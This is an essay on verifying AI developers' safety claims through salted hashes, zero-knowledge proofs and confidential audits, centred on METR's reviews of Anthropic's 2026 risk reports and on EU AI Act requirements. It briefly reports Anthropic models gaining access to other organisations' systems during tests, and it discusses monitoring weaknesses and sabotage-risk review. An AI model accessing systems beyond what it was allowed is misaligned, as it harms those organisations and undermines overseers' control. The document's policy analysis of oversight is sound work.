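Selective disclosure lets the developer reveal part of a signed record without a zero-knowledge proof. The operator hashes each entry with its own salt and signs the list of hashes. To reveal one entry, the developer gives the regulator the entry and its salt, and the regulator hashes them together and checks that the result is on the signed list. Digital driving licences commonly use this method to show that the holder is over 18.

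The operator can include answers as well as facts. For example, it could list about 700 thresholds, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in steps of 1%, and state whether the compute was below each one. If the operator puts these answers in a Merkle tree, the developer can reveal any one of them with ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The developer could then answer a question about almost any new threshold, even if the operator no longer existed. The evaluator could do the same for all 101 possible scores.

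Salted hashes work as well as a zero-knowledge proof for checking a single signed figure against a threshold. They fail when the answer requires a calculation that the operator didn't anticipate. To answer the question about the busiest week, the developer would have to reveal all 90 daily totals, which would expose its training schedule. Salted hashes also can't hide the operator's identity. Two regulators can tell they have seen the same record because both see the same signature, but this doesn't matter if they already know whose record it is.

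### What a reader can notice

In a confidential audit, an outside expert reads the evidence and promises to keep it secret. Jurkovic and colleagues, from the evaluator METR, read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and reviewed its section on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and training. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

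If Anthropic had instead offered zero-knowledge proofs about its monitoring, a regulator could have asked whether software checked a certain share of the models' work and whether staff reviewed the flagged cases within a week. Both answers might have been yes, and the withheld examples would still have stayed hidden. An outsider who didn't know about those examples couldn't have written a predicate about them. Even an insider would have struggled to define in equations what makes an example reflect badly on a monitoring system.

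A yes-or-no answer can also hide how close a figure is to the limit. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A proof that this factor was below 2 would have been valid, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

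A more careful predicate could account for uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's own estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate would have failed if the regulator had required the upper end of the interval to be below 2. But the regulator has to think of that requirement before it sees the data, while a reader can think of it afterwards.

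Preparing records for a reader can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other similar or worse case. In July it could have proved that its search had found three incidents, but neither the proof nor the regulator's check would have revealed the transcripts it had missed.

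### The limits of confidential access

Reading evidence takes a lot of skilled work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Few evaluators could do this for every developer and every new model, whereas a regulator can check a thousand proofs about signed records in a few minutes.

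Outsiders also can't check the auditor's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore must rely on METR's conclusion much as the regulator relies on the operator's signed sentence.

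METR partly solves this by telling readers whether the missing evidence mattered. The summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't have helped much with the redacted evidence about research speed. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR and Anthropic would first have had to agree on what it meant.

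Most claims about AI risk have this problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Compute totals and test scores are exceptions because they are numbers with agreed limits. An auditor who has read everything could sign a record of such numbers. The developer could then use that record in proofs for customers or foreign regulators who would never get the same access.

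### What regulators can demand

A regulator with the power to obtain a record has little use for a proof about it. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, companies must keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the number of parameters, the origin of the training data and the computing resources used, for example in FLOP. A proof that the compute was below 10^26 FLOP wouldn't satisfy such a request. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, but hackers could still steal the files.

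California doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they use, so a proof would give its regulators information they don't routinely get now. Customers, insurers and foreign governments usually can't order a developer to hand over its records, so without a proof they often have only the developer's unsupported word.

The rules on assessors apply to people and organisations. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts, who must be qualified and independent of AI providers. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Such an expert or auditor could use a proof as evidence but would still have to make the judgement. American rules may change, because Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would pre-empt significant parts of state law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise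 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence under the draft.

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 mentions zero-knowledge proofs. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets mentions them in a recital, which says that member states should build privacy-preserving technologies like these into the wallets. But the recital isn't binding, and it is about personal data. The operator's signature has a firmer legal basis. EU law forbids courts from rejecting a signature just because it is electronic, and it gives a "qualified" signature, which meets stricter technical rules, the same legal effect as a handwritten one. In a European lawsuit, a developer would probably do better to show the signed record itself, under whatever confidentiality the court allows.

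### Proofs as part of an audit

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes ZKMLOps, a framework that fits proofs into an ordinary audit. In its example, a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit scores come from an approved model. When the auditor sends a request, the institution's engineers write down what they will prove, which proof system they will use and which weaknesses they accept. The institution then commits to the model and proves that it produced a given score from approved input data. For a test model with 7,800 parameters, making the proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds.

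The auditor still has to find out where the approved data came from, whether the proved statement matches the regulator's requirement, and whether the institution uses the same model for its customers before certifying it. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proof as one input to the compliance decision, and write that this kind of auditing "relocates" trust without eliminating it. They are less careful when they describe the workflow, in which the audit returns "compliant" once the proof shows that the declared model produced the output.

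Scaramuzza and colleagues' best argument against relying only on confidential access is that an auditor can store a proof and check it again months later. A second auditor could repeat the check without the institution's help, but would need similar access to Anthropic to repeat METR's work. They haven't yet tested the framework in industry, so it is unclear how much weight working auditors would give to its proofs.

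Bamberger and colleagues are more ambitious and consider using zero-knowledge proofs to add to, and potentially replace, existing law and practice. When they searched the legal literature in 2020, they found a few dozen mentions of such proofs and only two substantive discussions. They suggest evaluating policies on five criteria: better enforcement, technological self-reliance, efficiency, stickiness and specificity.

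Only some requirements in AI law are specific enough for a circuit to check. "Fewer than 10^26 operations" is, once somebody has defined an operation. But no circuit can check whether a company used its "best judgement", which is the Commission's standard for compute estimates. To accept proofs, regulators will have to replace some flexible standards with exact rules, which are easier to check but often easier to game.

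### Who pays the issuer

The developer usually pays the issuer, but this affects issuers differently. A data-centre operator charges by the hour, so it has a reason to count every hour. If the regulator requires the signed record to match the invoice, leaving out a tenth of the 25.9 million chip-hours would cost the operator €2.6 million at one euro per hour. The developer could secretly repay the operator through another contract, but an investigator might find that payment.

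An evaluator that charges a fixed fee earns the same whatever the score, but it still has an incentive to score favorably, because a developer who dislikes the result can hire another evaluator for the next contract.

METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research speed, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because of other ties. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for accountants.

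METR disclosed the social ties itself, and its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring suggests that those ties haven't stopped it from speaking out. Its position has also become somewhat stronger. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who started work under older terms. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and can still end the arrangement.

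Changing who hires and pays the auditor can make a large difference. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could assign and pay evaluators in the same way.

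Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. Anyone who plotted the reported readings could see the suspicious cluster. If every factory had instead sent a zero-knowledge proof that its auditor's signed reading was below the limit, the regulator would have received only valid proofs and could not have seen the cluster.
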